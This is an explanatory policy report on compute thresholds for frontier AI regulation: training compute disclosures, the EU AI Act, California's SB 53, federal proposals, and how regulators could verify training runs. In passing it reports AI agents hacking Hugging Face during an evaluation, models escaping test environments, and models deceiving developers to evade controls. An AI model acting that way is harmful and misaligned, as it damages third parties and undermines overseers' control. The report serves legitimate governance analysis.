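GPT-5 poses a different problem for thresholds because the comparison is with OpenAI's own earlier model. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months before. Transformer gives two reasons. The first is that OpenAI was short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up perhaps half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and customers. The second is that researchers had found more efficient ways to improve a model than more pre-training, especially reinforcement learning.

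Ranking OpenAI's models by compute would therefore have misidentified the most capable one. But a regulator monitoring the companies with the most chips would still have been watching OpenAI. The performance effect may hold for a company's total compute even when it fails for a single training run, since OpenAI could use the compute it didn't need for pre-training GPT-5 to find better methods.

Epoch AI's researchers expected the dip to be temporary, with GPT-6 returning to larger training runs. OpenAI's loss figures are at least compatible with that. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing that pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. The loss then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards.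 According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The shape of the curve is also open to question, because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact.

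### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's co-founders, said that outsiders overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP each, many of them far less, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. Kaplan went further the same day, writing, according to 机器之心, that algorithms now account for most of the growth in ability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. These claims are striking because McCandlish and Kaplan were co-authors on the scaling laws of 2020.

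The claim fits what Anthropic had said before. Willison quotes a message from early 2025 in which Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the rental prices given earlier, $30 million buys between 1 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but nearly two years later most of them were apparently still under 10^26 FLOP.

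They had nevertheless become better at predicting text. Anthropic's pre-training loss fell from 0.279 for the Sonnet models to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. If most of these models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't affect pre-training loss. Pre-training itself must have become considerably more efficient.

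All of this relies on the company's own statements. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and no counting method. The method could matter a lot, because Kaplan also says that Anthropic uses huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. In the hypothetical project in the first section, the same work came to 6 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP depending on what was counted. "Most" models could mean all but the strongest one or two. The statement also covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased ones, and the best of these, which Anthropic already uses internally, scores almost 7 points above Fable 5.2.

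Anthropic also has an interest in these claims, since it had just sold shares to the public and efficient training was a central part of its pitch to investors. It has also called since June for a lower compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish concedes that this threshold might burden Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs, although he can't see their data (IT之家 reports both remarks). His concession makes a purely self-serving motive less likely, but the numbers are still hard to check.

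METR, an outside group, reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had given METR unreleased test scores and access to its researchers, but it redacted much of the published report. McCandlish said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The public therefore has some independent evidence of rapid progress, but none it can read for the compute totals. A METR employee quoted by thezvi, writing in a personal capacity, also thinks that gains in compute efficiency account for a large part of the acceleration in AI research, and therefore prefers loss to compute as a measure.

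In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McCandlish says the incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. California's AI safety law did not cover the attack, according to the headline of Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. But the threshold may not be the only reason, because a law can also fail to cover an incident because of how it defines one.

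How the disclosure affects the argument of Pilz, Heim and Brown depends on how much compute Anthropic's rivals use. If they also train below 10^26 FLOP, then 10^26 is the wrong threshold, but the biggest runs may still produce the best models. If they use several times more compute and get weaker models, training compute no longer ranks models by capability. xAI's Grok 4 fits this second case, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it dates from July 2025, and a year of better algorithms would be enough to explain why a model trained with less compute overtook it. Nobody outside the companies can make the comparison for models from the same month.

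### Thinking for longer

A finished model can also perform better without further training if it uses more compute on each question. It can reason at greater length and catch some of its mistakes, or it can make several attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time, twenty independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 88% of the time, and a program that can recognise correct solutions can pick it out. Extra attempts help far less when nothing can check the answer, as with much advice and most long-range planning.

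Long reasoning takes little compute compared with training. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate a token. A 500-token answer therefore takes 10^14 FLOP, and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes 10^16. A thousand attempts of that length at one problem take 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American threshold. One H100 at 40% utilisation could run them all in seven hours, though utilisation is usually lower when chips generate text.

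A developer's pre-release tests may understate what a model can do when a user lets it reason for longer than the tests did. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can also perform very differently if one user allows a minute of reasoning and another allows a day.

Ord argued in a 2025 paper that the consequences of inference scaling depend on where the extra compute goes. If it goes into answering users, a model's weights matter less by themselves, because a thief or hobbyist who has them still needs many chips to get the best performance at any significant scale. He thought governance by training thresholds would then no longer work as intended. If the extra compute goes into training, where a model reasons at length and its successor learns to reach the same answers quickly, the effect could range from reviving the old scaling trend to producing AI systems that repeatedly improve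 themselves.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of 2026 suggest that both have happened. A law can count the compute used for reasoning during training, but adding the compute used for reasoning during use would create an odd rule. A popular but harmless chatbot would reach 10^26 FLOP after a trillion simple answers at 10^14 FLOP each, while a single dangerous project could finish after using 10^19 FLOP.

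A regulator that uses a training compute threshold to decide which models to test could test them with extra compute for reasoning. A tester could give a model 10, 100 and 1,000 times the usual compute per task and record how its success rate changes. If the rate is still rising at 1,000 times, the model's ordinary score is a poor guide to what a well-funded user could do with it. This wouldn't help with models below the threshold, because they wouldn't be tested.

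### What a broken link would look like

The link between compute and capability would look broken if a new dangerous ability appeared first in a model trained with, say, a tenth of the compute that rivals were using at the time, with all totals counted the same way and post-training included. If that happened two or three times, and the smaller model had not learned from a bigger one, filtering for the largest runs would no longer be much use for that kind of ability. A small model that matches last year's large one is not evidence of a break, because Pilz, Heim and Brown predict it. Nor is a single disappointing large run such as GPT-4.5.

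A shrinking delay between the leader and everyone else would also make a compute filter less useful, even if the largest runs always came first. A two-year gap gives governments time to prepare, while a two-month gap mostly just lets them identify the next company to take the lead. ChinaTalk's figure of six to seven months falls in between, but it is an average over abilities, so a particular skill such as finding software flaws might spread sooner.

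To show that compute had stopped mattering at all, a developer would have to train a model with ten times the compute, using the same methods and equally good data, and find it no better at anything. No result published so far comes close to that. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it to discover better algorithms. He objects to using the total compute of a single training run as a measure of what the model can do.

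Pre-training loss may not be a reliable substitute for training compute. 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026, with no matching acceleration on the capability index. Kaplan also points out that a developer could easily game a limit on pre-training loss by making the loss look worse without harming the final product, or by pairing a smaller base model with much heavier reinforcement learning.

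The companies could resolve most of the uncertainty by telling one outside body how much compute they used to train each recent model, split between pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and which other models it learned from. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Those evaluators could compile the totals by a single method and publish only the ranking, which would show whether the models trained with the most compute are still the most capable without giving competitors the figures.

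## Whether developers' own reports give governments early notice

A developer knows how large a training run will be before anyone else does, so the simplest way for a government to find out is to require the developer to report it. How much warning this gives depends on which companies must report, what they must count, when the report is due, who receives it and whether anyone checks it. Some rules require notice of the training run itself. Others use training compute only to decide which companies the rest of the law covers, and a government relying on these may not learn about a model until it is on sale.

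### Rules that require notice of a run

The 2023 US executive order required notice under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. A company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the work, how it protected the model's parameters, and the results of its safety tests. Anyone who acquired a cluster able to perform more than 10^20 FLOP per second also had to report it. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, so the 29,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would not have had to be reported, but the model trained on it would have.

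In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly. A company would have had to disclose any such run under way or planned for the next six months, and officials could have asked follow-up questions. The department had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act also requires notice, at a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, a company that develops a general-purpose model and offers it in the EU (the model's "provider") must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. According to a recital, providers can know this before training ends because they have to set aside the chips in advance. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before starting the main pre-training run. A provider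 may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but it must still notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, for instance because many businesses use it.

### Laws that use compute to decide who is covered

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

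A company gains this legal status by starting a run, but it doesn't have to tell the state that it has done so. Its first duty for a particular model usually comes at release, when it must publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The report need not include the amount of training compute.

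Large developers must also publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, and review it every year. The law mostly lets them decide what the plan contains. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as simply requiring developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

The table compares these three sets of rules.

| | 2023 US order, with the Commerce proposal | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
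|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies training or planning a model above 10^26 | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^26, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| What counts | Operations used in training | All training, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | The original run and the developer's later modifications |
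| When the report is due | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months | Within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will | At release; every three months on risks from internal use; within 15 days for incidents |
| Who receives it | Commerce Department | European Commission | The public at release; the state's Office of Emergency Services for internal risks and incidents |
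| Who checks the total | Commerce, by asking questions | The Commission, which can demand documents and test the model | No agency has this task |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, like SB 53, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The most visible difference in New York's law is that developers have 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a safety incident. The shorter deadline helps officials respond to an incident, but it doesn't give them notice of a training run.

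The rules differ widely in how early they give governments notice. Suppose a large developer decides in August to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. It starts on 1 January, finishes in mid-April, uses the model internally from then on and releases it on 1 September. Under the Commerce proposal, the developer would have reported the plan in that October's quarterly report, before training began. The EU's rule would require notice by mid-January, over seven months before release. In California, the Office of Emergency Services might receive a confidential summary of risks from the model's internal use by mid-July. The public report would come out with the release.

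### What each law counts

SB 53 settles one of the counting questions from the first section by requiring the total to include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint that training compute leaves out reinforcement learning therefore doesn't apply to this law. Because the total is cumulative, a model that starts at 7 × 10^25 FLOP and receives four updates of 10^25 each ends at 1.1 × 10^26. It becomes a frontier model with the fourth update, although no single stage reached the threshold.

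SB 53 is less clear about a company that modifies another's model. If a start-up fine-tunes a published model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the resulting model is over the threshold because the original run counts. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, above-threshold compute for the model. The start-up hasn't, so it seems to fall outside the definition.

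SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered some of these companies. The version in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covered a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute level chosen by a state agency and cost more than $10 million. At $2.80 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $10 million buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines treat a company as a new provider if its modification takes more than a third of the original model's compute, which in this example is 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 13 times what $10 million buys. Few companies fine-tune on that scale. All these rules exempt small firms that adapt a large model, but they also miss some adaptations that make the model more dangerous.

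SB 53's definition does not mention synthetic data or the compute used to train a teacher model, so a distilled student counts as a small model however capable it is. The hypothetical project in the first section used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, 10^25 for synthetic data and 1.5 × 10^25 for an abandoned run. On a plain reading of SB 53, only the pre-training and reinforcement learning count, for a total of 8 × 10^25, and including the synthetic data would raise it to 9 × 10^25. The Californian law would cover the model only if the synthetic data and the abandoned run both counted.

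Under the European threshold, nobody would need to argue about these items, because the pre-training compute alone is six times the limit. This is an underrated advantage of setting a threshold well below the leading models. The choice of counting method then decides the outcome only for less capable models, where a mistake matters less.

### How many models would have to report

A low threshold also covers more models each year. The earlier forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 comes from Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Its 90% ranges are wide, at 103 to 306 models for the lower threshold and 45 to 148 for the higher one. The paper also considers a moving threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, which would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

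An office with a few dozen specialists could look closely at 15 models a year but probably not at 100, most of which would be ordinary by then. Even 100 notices a year would involve little paperwork if developers only had to report that they were training a model of a given size. The forecast increase is a bigger problem for laws that use the same compute threshold to impose testing and publication duties.

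Kumar and Manning made their forecast in 2025, when leading developers were expected to keep enlarging their training runs. If other companies have become as sparing with compute as McCandlish says Anthropic is, fewer models than they predicted will pass 10^26. The number of models above 10^25 should change less, since leading models can use several times less compute and still exceed that threshold.

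A moving threshold would keep the workload steady but weaken early notice. A developer can compare its planned run with a fixed number, but it would need to know what its competitors are doing to compare it with the largest run so far, and they keep that secret. A regulator could solve this by publishing a figure each year, based on the confidential reports it receives.

### 10^25 or 10^26

In the autumn of 2026, American politicians and companies argued about the compute threshold. Anthropic had published a framework for federal legislation in June, and in October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had welcomed the shorter federal review period, attacked the draft's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s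 *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP to train, so the threshold is about 100 times too low to single them out. Complying with safety rules costs large and small companies similar amounts, which only the large ones can easily afford. On this view, Anthropic's proposal would protect Anthropic from competition.

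Sacks's figure is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Both could be right if Anthropic trains far more efficiently than its rivals, but neither gave totals for particular models. Legislators are choosing between two thresholds without knowing which models lie between them.

Whether Sacks is right to worry about start-ups depends less on the FLOP figure than on the size test that goes with it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the June framework would apply only to developers that build very large models and have either over $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million at the rental price used earlier. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in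 research spending could afford that run and would still be exempt.

That answers most of the objection for as long as the size test stays in the bill, but the rules could eventually cover ordinary software companies. The cost of 10^25 FLOP should fall as chips improve, and successful software companies grow. A firm with $600 million in AI sales that trained its own customer-service model above 10^25 FLOP would be covered even if its model were years behind the frontier. Congress could deal with this by having an agency raise both thresholds on a schedule.

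The size test also exempts some companies that a regulator would want to know about. The start-up described earlier, which could pay for four runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year and still spend less than $1 billion, would be exempt under the June framework if it had no large AI revenue. SB 53 handles this case better because it gives every developer above the compute threshold some duties and bases only the heavier ones on revenue. A federal law could do the same at 10^25 FLOP and require small companies only to give notice of the run. This would give the government early warning with very little burden on start-ups, so it is odd that people publicly debate the threshold and the burden as one question.

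The argument for going below 10^26 is stronger than Sacks allows. SB 53's duties apply only to frontier models, so a company that has one doesn't have to report on its other models. If McCandlish is right about the Claude models released in 2026, California could not have required a transparency report for most of them, even though some advanced the frontier. Anthropic may have published equivalent documents anyway, but a reporting law is supposed to work even when a company would rather not report.

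### The Hugging Face attack

McCandlish blames the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, calls the gap in SB 53 a mistake. But the law also has a separate definition of a reportable incident.

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: theft or alteration of a model's parameters that results in death or injury, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, to which the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion apply. The fourth applies even without harm, when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

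A break-in at a software company does not fit the first three clauses unless somebody gets hurt or the damage is enormous. Baker Botts noted in November that none of the incidents the leading companies had disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The deception clause fits better. According to METR's report of August 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during an evaluation of their hacking skills. A lawyer could argue that a hacking test is not designed to provoke deception of the developer. But the state would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, not merely attacked somebody else.

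So SB 53 might not have required a report even if the models involved were over 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether they were. If they were under it, the threshold alone exempted them, because the law encourages incident reports on smaller models but doesn't require them. McCandlish's explanation could therefore be true but incomplete. Even with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the law most likely wouldn't have covered the attack under the same definition of an incident.

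On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for strengthening its AI laws. The official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), says they follow dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. The recommendations would have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. None of these main recommendations sets a new FLOP threshold. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would also have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents.

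Independent testing during training would do more to give governments early notice than lowering the threshold in the existing law, because an evaluator can't test a half-trained model without knowing that the run exists. The state would still have to decide which runs need an evaluator, probably by compute or company size.

### A separate review of the threshold

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change how the law defines frontier models and frontier developers. The first report is due on 1 January 2027. The department's entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no filing yet. The department can only advise, so any new threshold needs a vote in the legislature.

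The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the law's criteria for this review. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also look at thresholds used elsewhere and hear from industry, academics and open-source developers.

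Training compute does well on the first of these criteria, since the developer plans it in advance. It is only moderately simple, given the arguments about synthetic data and abandoned runs, and it is hard for outsiders to verify. Revenue is easier to verify for a listed company, which publishes audited accounts, but past sales are a poor guide to the company's next model. Anyone with access to the model can verify test results, but these aren't available before training. No single measure meets all the statute's criteria, which may be why it already combines two.

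California had heard the case against compute thresholds before it passed SB 53. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* summarises an expert report from June 2025, which found that fixed thresholds miss risky small models and catch harmless large ones. The experts preferred to judge a model by its abilities, its uses and its behaviour under attack. The legislature still chose a fixed threshold and added the yearly review.

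Under the November recommendations, CalMatters says, developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could cap this computing. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human help. Automating AI development consists mostly of running finished models and testing ideas, so training totals leave out much of the computing involved.

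Compute that AI agents use for AI development would also be harder to report honestly than a training run, which has a beginning, an end and a product. The same model on the same chips may repair both a company's billing system and its training software. Somebody at the company has to label each job, and if the state caps one category, the company has a reason to use the other label.

### Proposals in Congress

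No federal law requires notice of a training run, though several proposals would regulate developers in other ways. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI safety advocates judged Anthropic's draft worse than the FRONTIER Act.

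Under Anthropic's draft, developers would publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would register with the department and review each developer regularly. The developer could pay them, as long as payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic conceded that its wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

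Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November. He proposed a mandatory risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If the company had to send that assessment to an agency, the government would regain the early notice that the 2023 order provided, in some cases somewhat sooner than the European notice. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

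Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global risks, thinks Congress doesn't yet have the votes to overcome a presidential veto and is also unlikely to override California's rules soon. The state legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the November recommendations have no legal force until it acts on them. Of these laws, only the European one currently requires notice of a training run.

### Can anyone check the number?

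Outside estimates can expose little more than a gross understatement, so an outsider usually can't verify a reported total near the threshold. Suppose a developer says its model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's best estimate is 1.2 × 10^26. Even if Epoch AI grades its estimate as "confident", the 90% range runs from 4 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^26, so the developer's figure is well inside it. A report of 10^25 for the same model would look suspicious, but it could still be true if the developer had found a much more efficient design.

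An agency can do better if it has the right to see records. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and give the Commission that documentation on request, even for models below 10^25 operations. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. SB 53 gives California no such power to request compute totals. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. They count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the system for years, and they want the state to build up its capacity for evaluation.

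Officials can check a company's safety plan more easily than they can check whether it has crossed the compute threshold. They can compare the plan with the published test results, and an outside evaluator can repeat some of the tests. But a company that believes its training compute is under 10^26 FLOP doesn't have to file anything, so officials have no claim to verify.

### What happens when a developer says nothing

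A company that reports nothing may have trained no large model, counted its compute differently or broken the law. California can't tell these apart under SB 53, because the law doesn't require companies below the threshold to declare that they are below it. A short yearly declaration from every firm with, say, more than 10,000 AI chips would fix this. A company that left out a run would then have made a false statement, which is easier to prosecute than a failure to volunteer information.

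California's penalty is modest. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes materially false statements about its compliance. That is about half a percent of the $194 million it costs to rent the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act allows larger fines on these providers, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which could mean $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales.

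Potential whistleblowers may deter concealment better than fines do. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and many people would have to stay silent to conceal a run of this size. But the protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster knows the compute total best and may not qualify. The November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters, but this would help only if the state also widened the range of jobs covered.

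Large developers have had little reason so far to hide their training runs. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish safety plans, which the major companies were already doing voluntarily, according to its preamble. If reporting a run under a stricter law meant a 90-day wait, an on-site evaluator and possibly a court order against release, developers would have a strong incentive to stay just under the threshold. Their good behaviour under today's light rules is therefore weak evidence of how they would report under the proposed ones.

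### Models that never go on sale

A company's most capable model is often unavailable to the public. For example, Anthropic's charts from December include an unreleased model that its staff already use and that scores well above its best product. A rule that applies only once a model is released would not cover such a model while the company kept it internal.

SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. This is the closest thing in the law to early notice. But a developer may propose a different "reasonable schedule", and the summary is about risk, so it needn't give the model's size or say when training began. The requirement also doesn't cover smaller developers, even if their model is over 10^26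 FLOP, or any model under 10^26 FLOP, however capable it is.

These internal-use summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. That is sensible, since they might describe weaknesses a hacker could exploit, but it means outsiders can't judge whether they contain anything useful. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report on safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined, but the law doesn't require a similar report on the summaries.

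The European rule gives governments notice before or during training, but its obligations apply to models that a company places on the market. A recital exempts a model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company that planned from the start to use a model only for its own research could therefore argue that it didn't have to notify the Commission. That argument would be weaker once the company used the model to build a product, but by then training would be long over.

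Amodei's proposed assessment before training or internal use would close both gaps if Congress defined "advanced" by something a company can measure beforehand, which in practice again means planned compute or spending.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

The most direct test is possible in Europe, where the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it current. Researchers could compare this list with Epoch AI's estimates of which models are above 10^25 FLOP. If several models with solid public estimates were missing, either the companies were not reporting or the Commission had accepted their arguments for an exemption. The Commission could say which without revealing trade secrets.

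The Commission knows when it was notified of each model, and it could ask the company when the main training run began and when it first used the finished model. Publishing only the median gaps between these dates would be enough to show how early the notices came. If they typically came before training or in its first weeks, that would show that self-reporting can provide the early warning its advocates want. If most came in the last two weeks before release, the government would have learned little more from them than from the companies' public announcements.

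Testing the reports' accuracy would take more cooperation. An agency could pick five or ten reported runs at random and have an auditor recount their compute from the original job records, using the same rules for synthetic data and abandoned runs. If the two counts agreed within a few tens of percent, the reported totals would be usable for a threshold at either 10^25 or 10^26. If they differed by a factor of three, 10^26 would be nearly useless as a legal boundary for models close to it, but 10^25 would still separate the leading models from the rest.

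An audit of reported training runs can't find unreported ones. To find those, an agency needs a record the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud company's bills or a count of chips by owner.

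## Whether regulators can observe training runs themselves

A training run of 10^26 FLOP occupies about 29,000 chips for a hundred days, so it leaves traces outside the developer's files. A satellite can photograph the building. The company that rents out the chips knows how long each customer uses them, and observers can often use readings from the chips to distinguish training from other work. Observers learn more about a run the closer they get to the chips, but they need more cooperation from the chips' owner.

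### Finding the site

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat, and the fans and chillers that remove it usually stand on the roof or beside the building. An analyst with a good satellite image can count them and estimate how much power the site can use. The size of the substation and the power lines gives a second estimate. Infrared images can also reveal undeclared data centres, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips.

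A site's power limits how much training it can do. By the earlier H100 figures, a hundred-day run needs about 4 megawatts to reach the European threshold and 40 to reach the American one. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the analyst also has to know roughly which generation of chips the site uses.

Epoch AI's public record of large AI data centres includes sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that these sites added capacity equal to about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026, enough for 24 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days. Three Johor data centres hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants, and one inspector could visit all three in a week.

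Identifying who uses the chips is much harder. ChinaTalk calls the tenants only "likely" Chinese. Financial information can help identify a tenant when photographs can't. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", and ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

An image also doesn't show what the chips are doing, and Ansari points out that AI training can't be distinguished from climate simulation or financial modelling by power use alone. Small runs use too little power to stand out. Training BLOOM, the 176-billion-parameter model that Hooker used as an example, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The 10^26 FLOP run would use about 270 times as much.

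A government can use satellite records to spot a large data centre well before anyone trains a model there, because construction takes many months. The records won't show when a training run starts, but the government will know which companies to ask.

### What a compute provider can see

Besides the chip-hours they bill for, compute providers record the types of chip, how the chips are connected, their power draw and their network traffic, according to Ansari. These records help providers run their systems efficiently and catch fraud. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers also use them to act as intermediaries between governments and developers by keeping evidence, checking developers' claims and in some cases enforcing the rules.

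Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the provider also find out who owns and runs a customer company and what it wants the chips for. The provider would then add up the customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold. It would not look at the customer's code or data.

At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million H100 chip-hours. A customer with 29,000 chips uses about 700,000 chip-hours a day. It would trigger a warning at a quarter of the threshold after 25 days and another at half after 50. For the European threshold, the first warning would come after two and a half days. Warning at a quarter leaves room for error in the assumed utilisation. Even if the chips had worked at their full 16-bit speed throughout, the true total at the first warning would be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still below 10^26.

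The provider may know sooner than that, because few customers can use 29,000 chips without reserving them in advance. But a company that answers chatbot queries on 29,000 chips would trigger the same warnings as one that trains a model, so a warning is only a reason to ask what the chips are being used for. A developer that owns its chips has no outside provider to count the hours it uses them.

### Customer checks in American law

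In January 2024 the US government proposed making some of these checks compulsory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when they knew a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large AI model with the potential to help in cyberattacks, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* explains. The proposal did not cover American customers, including the leading AI companies.

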